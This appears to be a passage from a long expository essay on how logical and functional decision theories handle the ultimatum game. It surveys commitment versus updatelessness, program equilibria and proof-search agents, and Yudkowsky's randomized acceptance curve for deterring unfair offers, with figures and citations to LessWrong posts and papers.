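The post extends the argument to any agent X to show that no agent does best in every problem. If X always names $1 against the rock, the rock gets $9 from X, while X averages at most $5 against itself. If X sometimes names more than $1, it averages less than $1 against the rock, and a rock with "$1" painted on it would do better.

One commenter objects that the game is unfair because the payoff depends on how a player came to name $9, not only on the number. The post's author answers that playing against a copy of yourself is a reasonable problem, and that excluding it would make the test of a theory too easy. A better reply, also from the comments, is that nobody could exploit the rock's advantage. Someone who replaced an LDT agent with a rock because rocks do well would have made a designed rock, which would average slightly less than $5.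 The post's argument rules out a theorem that LDT always does best, but it doesn't identify anything an LDT agent would benefit from becoming.

### Can the line be drawn formally?

The Proposer can't tell from the device's code alone whether someone designed it to extract money. A natural rock and a purpose-built robot could both implement the rule "accept only $9", so the Proposer also needs to know why it is facing that rule.

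LDT gives an answer if the description of the problem includes this information. In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail case, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret damaging to both parties unless the victim pays. Only payment can stop the program, and the blackmailer starts it only if they expect the victim to pay. A functional decision theorist refuses even when the program is already running, because if its decision procedure refuses, the blackmailer would probably not have started the program. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that it should refuse even if the blackmailer predicts imperfectly. The case of a $9 device is similar if its builder first predicted what this Proposer would do.

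*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* offers a way to diagram this, with one node for an agent's decision and another for the rule that produces it. One could draw an arrow from the Proposer's rule to the device's threshold if the builder chose the threshold by predicting the rule, and leave the arrow out for a rock. But whoever draws the diagram must first judge whether the threshold depends on the rule.

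That judgment can be difficult. The aggressor in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* always makes the same threat and is willing to carry it out occasionally to keep its other victims surrendering. One victim's refusal would not have prevented the threat, but refusals by most victims might have. Whether an LDT agent should treat this aggressor as a rock seems to depend on how many other victims decide in the same way it does, and LDT has no general method for working that out. The judgment is also difficult because builders have an incentive to make their devices look natural.

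Nor does the 55% rule follow from LDT's own formula. In Arbital's notation, an agent with decision procedure Q picks the policy π that maximizes

Σ U(o) · P(Q = π ▷ o),

where the sum runs over outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of each one, and the second factor is the probability of o on the supposition that Q outputs π. The formula takes the other player's response to each policy as given, however that player came to respond that way.

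Arbital describes how a clever opponent could exploit this. Add a third option to the Prisoner's Dilemma, "Nuke", which costs both players $100 if either chooses it. The opponent moves first, after simulating the LDT agent's choice of policy, and chooses Nuke unless that policy is to cooperate unconditionally. The formula selects the policy with the best result, which is now unconditional cooperation, so the LDT agent gives in to the threat. According to Arbital, a prudent agent should refuse, at least often enough to make the threat unprofitable, but deriving this is an open problem. The advice about the $9 device is likewise a plausible idea about how LDT agents should behave that the existing formula doesn't imply.

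### Does the advantage come from LDT or from commitment?

A CDT Responder would also like the Proposer to expect it to refuse low offers. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* suggests that the Responder could make a binding promise, before the offer, to pay a friend $10,000 if it accepts too little. Accepting $1 would then cost it a net $9,999, so it would refuse, and a Proposer who knew about the promise would offer $9.

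DiGiovanni argues that this undermines the claim that LDT agents outcompete CDT agents. A CDT agent can make commitments whenever it expects to benefit from them. It can also submit a program such as CliqueBot or FairBot, since doing so causes the other program to read it and respond. In a program version of the ultimatum game, a CDT Responder facing a Proposer that adjusts to the Responder's program would submit "accept only $9" and do just as well as an LDT Responder.

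LDT's defenders reply that commitments cost money and that an agent needs an opportunity to make them. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes a CDT agent as accepting a penalty to reduce its options, whereas a functional decision theorist facing an accurate predictor gets the benefit of a commitment without the penalty. Arbital adds that CDT agents work against themselves. In Newcomb's problem, before the predictor arrives, a CDT agent would pay $10 for an armed assistant who threatens to shoot it if it takes both boxes. Once the predictor has left, the agent would pay another $10 to make the assistant go away.

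The two kinds of agent clearly differ when the prediction comes before any chance to commit. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a blackmailer who has read an agent's original source code. The agent can still rewrite itself before the blackmailer acts, but a CDT agent sees no point, because rewriting itself can't change what the blackmailer has already read. So it pays when blackmailed, as the blackmailer predicted. A CDT Responder whose code the Proposer has already copied would also see no point in rewriting itself, so it would get $1, whereas an LDT Responder would get $9.

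*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes that people make a single "great commitment" to always do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. According to the post, this gives the same recommendations as functional decision theory without claiming that paying the driver in the city is rational in itself. It also argues that humans lose almost nothing by committing late, because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter. That seems right for humans, but a program's code can be copied before the program has had a chance to commit to anything.

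A commenter on DiGiovanni's post asks whether a CDT agent that makes such broad commitments has become an LDT agent. DiGiovanni thinks not, because a CDT agent has a reason to commit only where the commitment causes others to treat it better. In the coin-toss problem, which Vladimir Nesov introduced as "counterfactual mugging", the predictor asks for $100 if the coin lands the wrong way. A CDT agent that never had a chance to commit keeps its $100, while an updateless agent pays and gets nothing back. DiGiovanni argues that if situations like this were common, selection would favor the agents that keep their money.

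The CDT Proposer gets only $1 in these examples because it cannot commit to an offer in advance. If it could commit to offering $1 before the Responder chose a policy, a Responder that took the offer as fixed would accept. But an LDT Responder might treat the committed Proposer as a device built to extract money, and refuse often enough to make the commitment unprofitable.

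## Why is there no single answer when both players use a logical decision theory?

When only one player uses LDT, that player can work out how the other will respond to each policy and choose the policy with the best result. When both use LDT, each player's best policy depends on the other's, and neither player can treat the other's policy as fixed.

### Nine stable deals

Suppose both players choose policies. The Proposer chooses an offer s and the Responder chooses a lowest acceptable offer t, both whole numbers from 1 to 9. If s is at least t, the Responder gets s and the Proposer gets 10 − s. Otherwise, both get nothing.

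Every pair with s = t is a Nash equilibrium. A Proposer who offers less than t gets nothing, and one who offers more keeps less money. A Responder who raises t above s gets nothing, and one who lowers t still gets s. No other pair is an equilibrium. If s is greater than t, the Proposer would gain by cutting the offer to t. If s is less than t, the Responder would gain by lowering t to s. So there are nine equilibria, one for each deal from $1 to $9.

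Letting the Responder use any of the 512 policies adds equilibria but no new deals. Each of the 511 policies that accept at least one offer forms an equilibrium with the lowest offer it accepts.

Subgame perfection, as before, leaves only the $1 deal. Discarding dominated policies leads to the same deal, because for any given offer, accepting everything earns the Responder at least as much as any other policy. But both arguments depend on holding the offer fixed while comparing the Responder's replies. An LDT Responder facing a Proposer who predicts it does not treat the offer as fixed, so it has no reason to rule out the other eight deals.

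LDT has no replacement for these refinements. The Responder can reason that if it refuses everything below $9, a Proposer who predicts this will offer $9. The Proposer can reason just as well that if it offers $1 whatever it predicts, a Responder who predicts this will accept $1. Each argument assumes that the other player will adapt. If each player acts on its own argument, s is 1, t is 9, and both get nothing.

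### Two proof searches at once

Yudkowsky calls the case of two LDT players less straightforward than the one-sided cases and does not trace the proof search for it. But the procedure that Soares and Fallenstein define is exact enough to run on both sides. Suppose each agent starts at a payoff of $10 and works down to nothing. At each payoff it goes through its nine policies from 1 to 9, and it adopts the first one for which PA proves that the policy yields that payoff. Each agent's choice then depends only on what PA can prove, so the stage-by-stage calculation for modal agents gives the outcome:

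| Stage | Offer (s) | Lowest acceptable offer (t) | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | $8 | $2 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | $1 | $9 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 onward | 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |

At stage 0, every statement of the form "PA proves X" counts as true, so each agent takes the first policy on its list as if PA had proved that it yields $10. The policy doesn't yield $10, so from stage 1 onward the statement that it does no longer counts as proved. But "if I offer $2, I get $10" was true at stage 0 because the Proposer did not offer $2, so at stage 1 the Proposer offers $2. This continues until each agent has tried all nine policies.

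From stage 9 onward, each agent aims for the highest payoff that one of its policies has reliably earned. The Proposer got $9 by offering $1, and the Responder got $9 by rejecting anything less. These policies are incompatible, so both agents get nothing. Each then lowers its demand by a dollar at each stage until both demand $5, and after that nothing changes.

The even split has nothing to do with fairness. It arises because both agents start from the same demand and come down at the same pace. If we keep the Proposer's program as it is and only change the order in which the Responder goes through its policies, the result can be very different:

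| Order in which the Responder tests values of t | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | $5 | $5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 1 | $1 | $9 |
| 3, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 1 | $8 | $2 |

In the second order, each offer from $1 to $8 is first paired with a Responder who demands a dollar more, so it earns the Proposer nothing. Only the offer of $9 succeeds, because at that stage the Responder accepts everything. The Proposer can therefore prove that offering $9 yields $1, and the Responder can prove that accepting everything yields $9. The third order swaps the first two entries, so an offer of $2 is paired with a Responder who accepts $2. The Proposer can then prove that offering $2 yields $8, and the Responder has to accept the remaining $2.

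The $9 result is strange because the Proposer offers $9 to a Responder that would accept anything. PA cannot prove that the Responder has this policy without further assumptions about PA's own consistency. PA can prove "if I offer $5, I get nothing", but only because the Proposer does not offer $5. Searching from the top down does not rule out such spurious proofs when the other player is also running a search.

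For any two programs of this kind, the calculation gives one answer, but that answer depends on details that neither player has a reason to care about. If a player could choose the order of its list, it would choose an order that favors it, given the other player's list, and the other player could do the same.

### Coming down at different speeds

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes a similar process in a more developed theory, in the comments on Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). The learning agents in this theory first try to get their best possible payoff, then gradually lower their demands until some group of them reaches payoffs that it can guarantee. Kosoy compares this to a proof-based agent working down from its best outcome.

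In Kosoy's account, how fast an agent lowers its demands may depend on its prior beliefs and on how heavily it discounts the future. If two agents take about the same time to lower their demands, they end up on the Pareto frontier. If not, one may fall back on the policy that guarantees it the most in the worst case, while the other plays its best reply.

How quickly each player lowers their demand also affects the split. Suppose both players in the ultimatum game start by demanding $9, and the Proposer lowers their demand by $2 each time the Responder lowers theirs by $1. After three steps, the Proposer demands $3, which means offering $7, and the Responder would accept $6. They agree on the $7 offer, so the Responder gains by being slower. But if both players are too slow, they may take very long to agree or never agree. Kosoy notes that choosing a speed is like playing Chicken, the game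 in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Lowering a demand slowly corresponds to driving straight. The players therefore still have a bargaining problem, now over speed, and it is no easier than the original one.

### Limited proofs and default actions

The stage calculation assumes that each agent can find any proof that exists, but actual programs have to stop searching at some point. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed length, and check their results with the proof assistant Lean. They stress that when a search fails, a proof of the failure always exists but may be longer than the search limit.

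To prove that the Responder will settle for $5, the Proposer may need to prove that the Responder's searches at $9, $8, $7 and $6 all fail. If both programs have the same search limit, that proof may be too long for the Proposer to find, and the Responder has the same difficulty with the Proposer. A program that finds no useful proof takes its default action.

Duclaux and colleagues give an example from the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agents' default moves determine the outcome. DupocBot, a FairBot with a limit on proof length, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. When they meet with equal limits, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit is. This was an open problem until their paper. With the payoffs used earlier, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0.

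The proof works because "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in these programs. Exchanging the labels turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another proof of the same length. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates while CupodBot defected, which is impossible in a system that proves only truths. Both searches therefore fail, and by default DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Each program was searching for a proof of what the other does, but no such proof is short enough.

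Two bargaining programs could get stuck in the same way. If the Proposer's default is to offer $1, they would settle at $1 if the Responder's default is to accept it, and both would get nothing if the Responder's default is to refuse. This is possible but not proven, because the symmetry argument does not carry over to the ultimatum game, where the two roles are not interchangeable. But the possibility gives both players' programmers a reason to choose stubborn defaults.

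### The folk theorem for program games

All nine deals can still be stable when the players can read each other's programs. Tennenholtz's 2004 paper on program equilibrium contains a folk theorem, a result that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state the theorem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a set of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational, with some restrictions on the programs to make sure that they finish running.

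Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random. They are individually rational if each player gets at least its *minimax* payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the ultimatum game, the Proposer's minimax payoff is $0, because the Responder can refuse every offer. The Responder's is $1, because the lowest possible offer is $1 and the Responder can accept it. All nine deals meet both conditions.

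Outcomes that waste money can also be program equilibria. Suppose the Proposer's program offers $5 if the Responder's code matches a certain text, and otherwise offers $1. The Responder's program accepts the $5 half of the time if the Proposer's code matches another text, and otherwise refuses everything. Each player gets $2.50 on average. This is a program equilibrium because a Responder who switches to a different program gets at most $1, and a Proposer who switches gets nothing. The same outcome would not be an equilibrium in the ordinary game, because a Responder who was going to be offered $5 anyway would accept it every time.

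Like CliqueBot, the programs in Tennenholtz's proof compare texts and punish any difference, which makes them brittle. In the theorem, a player who can read the other's program can punish departures from an agreed outcome, and nearly any outcome can be the agreed one. Kalai and colleagues also studied such games in 2010, which can represent commitments by human institutions as well as by software.

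### Does newer work narrow the set?

Cooper and colleagues look for more robust programs that reach the same outcomes. Their programs build on one that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. If both players use it, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually ends because each simulated program has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating. With a shared source of random numbers, the new programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its minimax payoff. Without shared randomness, no program that relies on simulation can reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, and which outcomes are still reachable is an open question.

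This narrows the set, but it does not help the players choose among the nine deals. To reach a $5 deal, for example, the Proposer can submit a program that always offers $5, and the Responder can submit one that accepts only offers of $5 or more. Neither program has to simulate the other or read its code. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium in which players do not randomize remains a program equilibrium, as long as players may submit programs that ignore their opponent. All nine deals therefore remain equilibria under any restriction on programs that still allows these simple ones.

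Giving the programs only partial information about each other does not produce a single answer either. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the same equilibria remain at every level of transparency. If each player could always change what its program does without the other noticing, the stable outcomes without randomization would be exactly those of the original game, which in the ultimatum game are the nine deals.

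Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace programs with numbers that players adjust by learning. Each player's probability of cooperating depends on its own number and, with a weight γ, on the other player's. If γ is large enough, a player who raises its own number also makes the other more likely to cooperate, and selfish learning starts to move toward cooperation. For the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, their formula puts the threshold at

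γ = (3 + 1 − 2 − 0) / (2 + 3 − 1 − 0) = 0.5.

The formula describes when players move toward cooperation in symmetric games with two actions per player. In these games there is only one way for both players to cooperate, but two players can agree to divide $10 in many ways.

Even a game without haggling can have more than one consistent outcome. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a game in which one player reads a plain-language description of the other's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all. A player's strategy might be to share with anyone who would share with them. When two players use this strategy, it is consistent for both to share, but also for both to keep everything. Glass points out that following the chain of conditions for any finite number of steps does not select between these outcomes. In Glass's tournament, players using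 this strategy shared with each other, but that result depended on the judgment of the language model that applied the strategies.

### Running the same algorithm in different roles

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of an LDT agent do the same thing, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

In the ultimatum game, two copies of a program act differently because one makes an offer and the other replies. The program can only choose a pair of policies, one for each role. If it chooses well, s equals t and the copies make a deal. But the copies run the same algorithm in all nine possible deals, so that fact doesn't determine which deal they make.

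Being updateless does not determine which split the players agree on. Suppose the program chooses its pair of policies before it knows which role it will have, and each role is equally likely. With a deal at s, it expects half of s plus half of 10 − s, which is $5 whatever s is. It therefore has a reason to ensure a deal, but no reason to prefer a particular one. (An agent that disliked risk would prefer an even split, but the players here care only about the average amount of money.) This is much like the case of the copies that had to name different letters, where "A for 1, B for 2" was as good as the reverse. Copies can break such a tie arbitrarily, because both will break it the same way. Two programs written by different people may break it differently, and a program written to be a Responder has no reason to give equal weight to the Proposer's money.

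An early argument on LessWrong generalizes this. Suppose someone had written a program that maximizes its own payoff well in every game and also cooperates with itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. We could make it play any game against itself and record its payoff in each role. The results would be a canonical solution to every bargaining problem. Economists have proposed several bargaining solutions based on different assumptions but have not found one that everybody must accept. A general theory of maximizing one's own payoff is therefore unlikely to contain such a solution.

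Someone might still find a canonical solution, so this argument does not prove that none exists. A program can also play the ultimatum game against itself, as the proof-based program above does, getting $5 in each role. But a program with a different list may get a different amount, and LDT does not determine which list is right. Comparing source code and using Löb's theorem let programs enforce a deal once they are both looking for the same one. Finding a deal that both should look for is a separate problem, which better methods of enforcement do not solve. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a later post on the approach that Kosoy describes, makes a related criticism of the work on programs that prove things about each other. That work has the strongest results on this kind of cooperation, but they concern agents that people designed for specific games, not agents that cooperate because of how they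 reason in general.

### The record of an open problem

LDT's developers have acknowledged this gap from the start. In 2009, Yudkowsky published a list of problems that timeless decision theory could not solve. He wrote that the theory worked when the other agents' decisions depended only on the agent's own choice. The description of the predictor guarantees this in Newcomb's problem, and the symmetry of the game guarantees it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But if each player's decision depends on how the other's decision depends on its own, the result is an infinite regress, and Yudkowsky knew of no general way to resolve it.

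The list also included a problem from the economist Robin Hanson, in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four left out half of the pie, an eighth each, and keep a quarter each for themselves. All six members of the new majority do better than before. But the new majority can be broken up in the same way, as can every one after it, so no division is stable. In the ultimatum game, too many divisions are stable.

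This second problem remains even when the players can read each other's code. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* describes three pirates who each propose a division of ten gold coins. If two proposals match, the pirates adopt that division, and otherwise the coins go overboard. Whatever the three do, some pair could do better by agreeing to take the third pirate's share, and this is still true if modal agents play for the pirates. The post leaves open whether every game between modal agents that can randomize has an equilibrium on the Pareto frontier.

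In 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had derived a formal solution from scratch, in any plausible system, for the ultimatum game between two LDT agents. If LDT means doing what one would have committed to do, the game seems to become a race to commit, with neither side having an obvious advantage. A year later, Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory as a unified account of rationality for both decision theory and game theory. That is a fair description of how the theory treats predictors and copies, but the theory does not determine how two LDT agents would split the money.

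In a 2023 post, Dai lists game theory between updateless agents among the major remaining problems and calls it generally more confusing than anything CDT agents face. Dai knew of no definitive solution to any problem on the list and considered most of them wide open. Kosoy disagreed, citing the work on agents that gradually lower their demands. But Kosoy does not expect that work to yield a unique answer, and argues that no theory could, because a theory that always reached a single, symmetrical outcome against itself would do worse in Chicken than a rock that goes straight. The reasoning is much the same as with the rock that has "$9" painted on it.

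In Kosoy's view, agents with different priors will therefore reach different deals, and no prior is best in every situation. Dai replied that it would be "pretty unsatisfying" if the choice of prior turned out to be subjective or arbitrary. Kosoy thinks it clearly is subjective, in the sense that any learner has to start with some assumptions about which worlds are likely. If two players were dividing $10, the split would then depend partly on the assumptions each started with.

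## Does refusing unfair offers at random solve the problem?

Two LDT players can lose the whole $10 by insisting on different splits. Yudkowsky has suggested a way to limit this, informally and at first in private discussion. His suggestion assumes that each player already has a *fair point*, the split that player treats as its due, however it arrived at it. It does not derive the right split, but tells a player how to respond when the other player's offer or demand would leave it with less than its fair point.

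### The acceptance curve

Suppose the Responder's fair point is $5. Under Yudkowsky's proposal it accepts every offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer q with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

The Proposer therefore expects (10 − q) × p on average, and the Responder expects q × p.

| Offer | Probability of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
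| $4 | 0.83 | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 0.71 | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 0.62 | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 0.55 | $4.97 | $0.55 |

If the exponent were 1, the Responder would accept with probability 5/(10 − q), and the Proposer would expect exactly $5 from any offer up to $5, so it would have no reason to prefer a fair offer to a low one. With an exponent of 1.01, the Proposer's expected gain is 5 × (5/(10 − q))^0.01, which drops by a little under a cent for each dollar the offer falls below $5. A Proposer who knows these probabilities therefore does best by offering $5, which the Responder always accepts.

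Simpler policies do worse. If the Responder accepted every offer, a Proposer who predicted this would offer $1. If the Responder refused everything below $5, the same Proposer would offer $5, but two players who disagreed slightly about what is fair would get nothing. In Yudkowsky's example, one player thinks $5 is fair and the other thinks $4.99 is. Flat refusal would lose them the whole $10 over a one-cent disagreement, whereas a Responder following the curve turns down $4.99 only about once in 500 games.

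The curve only has to ensure that the Proposer gains nothing by offering less than the fair amount. It does not make the two players' gains equal. After a $1 offer, the Responder expects 55 cents and the Proposer nearly $5. A comment on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* gives the general condition. In a $10 game, the Responder must accept an offer q below $5 with a probability under 5/(10 − q). A higher probability would reward low offers, and a much lower one would destroy more money without making $5 any more attractive.

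A rule of this kind amounts to drawing the lowest acceptable offer at random, as noted in the same comment. Here, the Responder's minimum is $1 with probability 55%, $2 with 7%, $3 with 9%, $4 with 12% and $5 with 17%. But the Responder has to stick to the minimum it draws. An updateless Responder does this, while a CDT Responder does so only if it has bound itself in advance.

### When the Responder demands too much

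The Proposer needs a policy too, or Responders could profit by demanding $9. Yudkowsky gives it two options against a Responder that accepts only $9. It can offer $5, and both get nothing. Or it can offer $9 half the time and $1 the other half, so that the Responder averages $4.50, less than the $5 it could have settled for.

This is slightly stricter than the 55% that Yudkowsky allows against a device designed to accept only $9. The 55% figure works if the device really refuses everything else. But a Responder that demanded $9 and would also accept $1 would average 0.55 × $9 + 0.45 × $1 = $5.40, so it would gain by bluffing. At 50% it would average exactly $5 and gain nothing from the bluff.

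Smaller demands need smaller penalties. If the Responder accepts nothing below $6, the Proposer can offer $6 with a probability just under 5/6 and otherwise make a lower offer, which the Responder refuses. The Responder then averages just under $5 and the Proposer about $3.33. The table gives almost the same averages for a $4 offer, with the roles exchanged.

If both players follow these policies with a fair point of $5, they agree on $5 every time. Neither can gain by pretending to think a larger share is fair, or by settling for less, which would only give the other player the difference.

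### Twelve tokens and a game of Chicken

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) explains the scheme through a scene from a novel by Yudkowsky in which children learn to divide 12 tokens. The even split is six each. A child offered five, leaving seven for the other, should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7, and a child offered four should accept with a probability a bit further below 6/8. The teachers insist that refusing is not retaliation, since the other child may have made an honest mistake. The occasional refusal only removes any profit from making such mistakes on purpose.

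A reader of the post had suggested a simpler rule, in which the Responder accepts with a probability equal to the share offered. A Proposer who offers a share x then expects x(1 − x) of the money, which is largest when x is one half, so $5 is again the best offer. But the Responder accepts $4 only 40% of the time and $1 only 10% of the time, compared with 83% and 55% on Yudkowsky's curve, and refuses half of all $5 offers. On Yudkowsky's curve, the Responder accepts low offers about as often as it can without making them more profitable for the Proposer than offering $5.

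Samin applies the same calculation to threats. Suppose two drivers are playing Chicken. If one goes straight while the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets −1. If they crash, both get −100. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2. If one driver instead commits to going straight, Samin recommends that the other swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 from the coin toss. The other driver averages about −4, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving but far better than the −100 from never swerving.

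This calculation requires knowing what the other side would gain. If you don't know this, Samin advises not giving in at all. One commenter adds that the advice applies only to threats that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out. A bank's warning that it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage is not a threat in this sense, because repossessing the house is in the bank's interest anyway. A homeowner who ignored the warning on principle would lose the house.

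### Lenient Responders

The curve leaves the Proposer almost indifferent, so it works only if the Proposer has a fairly accurate idea of whom it is facing. Yudkowsky works out what happens if some Responders are more lenient than others. Suppose most accept $3 with 70% probability, which is worth 0.7 × $7 = $4.90 to the Proposer. A few "doves" accept it with 90% probability, which is worth $6.30. If a fraction d of Responders are doves and the Proposer cannot tell which, offering $3 beats offering $5 when

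4.90(1 − d) + 6.30d > 5, or d > 1/14.

So if more than one Responder in 14 is a dove, Proposers offer everyone $3. Responders who use Yudkowsky's own formula accept $3 slightly more often, about 71% of the time, which lowers the threshold to about one dove in 78.

The stricter Responders can compensate by refusing more often. If a quarter of Responders are doves, the rest must accept offers of $3 less than 65% of the time to keep them unprofitable. If half are doves, the rest must accept less than 53% of the time. Yudkowsky suggests that people's harsh refusals in experiments may make sense for this reason.

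But the doves benefit from the others' strictness without sharing the cost. While doves are rare, everyone gets $5. Once they are common enough for Proposers to offer $3, a dove averages $2.70 and a stricter Responder $2.10. In both cases, doves do at least as well as stricter Responders, as long as Proposers can't tell them apart. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* compares accepting low offers to overfishing. LDT Responders who know that they all run the same procedure have a reason to be strict, because each is in effect choosing for the whole group. Their choice doesn't influence Responders who decide in some other way.

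### The same curve around $9

Nothing in the formula singles out $5. A Responder whose fair point is f can accept a lower offer q with probability

((10 − f) / (10 − q))^1.01.

With f = 9, the Responder accepts $9 for certain, $5 about 20% of the time and $1 about 11% of the time. The Proposer expects $1.00 from offering $9 and 98 cents from offering either $5 or $1, so it offers $9 if it treats the acceptance probabilities as fixed. The same construction works for each of the nine deals, so the Responder can use it to enforce a fair point but not to work out which point is fair.

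Readers noticed this quickly. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes trying the method on a boss before an annual review. The employee promised a 100% chance of staying for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one, and 50% if put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee stayed after a ten-sided die came up 6. A commenter wondered why anyone with the power to publish such a curve would settle for half, and suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share offered.

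That particular curve backfires because the Proposer does best by offering two thirds of the money, which the Responder accepts only four times in nine, so the Responder averages $2.96. Another commenter pointed out the flaw but conceded that it could be fixed, and the curve around $9 fixes it. The same commenter argued that an ideal Proposer would refuse to reward such a policy and would make offers that leave the greedy Responder averaging less than $5.

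This is a good reply if the Proposer's fair point is $5. But a Proposer who thought $1 was fair could use the same method against a Responder who insisted on $5. It would offer $5 slightly less than 20% of the time and otherwise make offers that the Responder refuses, so that the Responder averages less than $1. The comments on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* compare choosing a curve to a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a curve that aims for half counts as cooperation and one that aims for more counts as defection. But someone who makes that comparison has already decided that half is the cooperative amount.

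Yudkowsky takes $5 as the fair share from outside the theory, and suggests the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing joint gains, as one possible source. He acknowledges that the way this notion of fairness is derived may look arbitrary. He claims only that once others expect a certain split, it is stable, because no one gains by exaggerating or understating their share. This would be equally true if everyone expected Responders to get $9.

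Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) already has a chapter on the randomization of promises and threats. Yudkowsky writes that he would not be surprised to find a similar analysis in the large literature on the ultimatum game.

### The cost of an honest disagreement

Suppose the Proposer sincerely believes that $4 is fair and offers it to a Responder whose fair point is $5. The Responder refuses about 17% of the time, so together the players lose an average of $1.68 out of $10. Compared with an even split, the Proposer loses about a cent and the Responder loses $1.67, even though neither was trying to take advantage of the other.

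The loss grows with the distance between the two fair points. For an offer q below the Responder's fair point f, the share of deals that fail is roughly (f − q)/(10 − q). A third of deals fail if each player thinks it deserves $6, 57% if each thinks it deserves $7, and 89% if each thinks it deserves $9.

A commenter on *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* asks why the Responder should randomize. If the Proposer knows the Responder's policy, a flat refusal to take less than $5 works just as well. If it doesn't know, no policy can influence its offer. The post's author replies with a case where both players demand $60 out of $100. Flat refusal leaves both with nothing, while accepting the $40 offer with a probability just under 40/60 gives the Proposer about $40 on average and the Responder about $26.67. Randomizing therefore reduces the loss when the players disagree. It gives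 a well-informed Proposer no better reason to be fair, and according to a commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, it may give an overoptimistic one an excuse to make a low offer and hope the Responder accepts.

Players could reduce the loss by revising their fair points after many refusals. In the novel, the children expect refusals to become rarer as they converge on a shared idea of what is fair. A commenter on Samin's post worries that revising a fair point in response to refusals makes a player exploitable again, and that without revision the losses in complicated real negotiations could be almost as bad as if nobody ever gave in. The answer in the thread is that children learning together may revise, but adults facing strangers probably should not, and certainly not toward an asymmetric split. This protects the players from manipulation, but leaves the disagreement as costly as before.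 (Yudkowsky's 2013 scheme, in which both sides concede in steps, is another attempt to keep that cost down.)

Outside the ultimatum game, a player can usually make another offer after a refusal. If the Responder judged each new offer separately, the Proposer could start at $1, add a dollar after each refusal, and never have to offer more than $5. The Responder might therefore resolve to accept nothing below $5 after a first refusal. But another commenter points out that the Proposer can then offer $1 first, which the Responder accepts about half the time, and offer $5 if that fails. The Proposer averages about $7 and the Responder about $3.

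The same commenter suggests refusing every early offer from such a Proposer and deciding at random only whether to accept its final one. This works if the Responder can tell which offer is final. A seller may also come back with a lower price for an honest reason, such as another buyer dropping out. The Responder would want to accept that offer, but often can't tell it from a bargaining tactic.

### Why should the other side adjust?

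So far, the Proposer has learned the Responder's curve and chosen its best reply. But the Responder fixes its curve without adjusting to the Proposer, so DiGiovanni's objection to one-sided commitments applies here too. A Proposer may likewise decide to offer $1 whatever the Responder's curve, expecting many Responders to give in because the offer cannot change.

In the table, a Proposer who always offers $1 averages $4.97 against Responders who follow Yudkowsky's curve, only 3 cents less than by offering $5. Against a Responder who accepts everything, it gets $9, which is $4 more than by offering $5. So if Proposers cannot tell the two kinds of Responder apart, always offering $1 earns more on average than always offering $5 when at least one Responder in 138 accepts everything.

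A steeper curve gives better protection against stubborn Proposers, but it also leads Responders to refuse more honest offers. With an exponent of 2 instead of 1.01, Responders accept $1 only 31% of the time, and always offering $1 pays only if more than 36% of Responders accept everything. They also refuse an honest $4 offer 31% of the time instead of 17%.

Samin replies that the Responder keeps the same policy even if the Proposer has committed to offering $4, and so still accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The Proposer then does slightly worse on average than if it had offered $5, so a sensible Proposer would not make the commitment. This is correct for a Proposer that knows it will face this policy, but it does not address one that commits because it expects a more lenient Responder, and that avoids learning the Responder's policy for fear of having to lower its demand.

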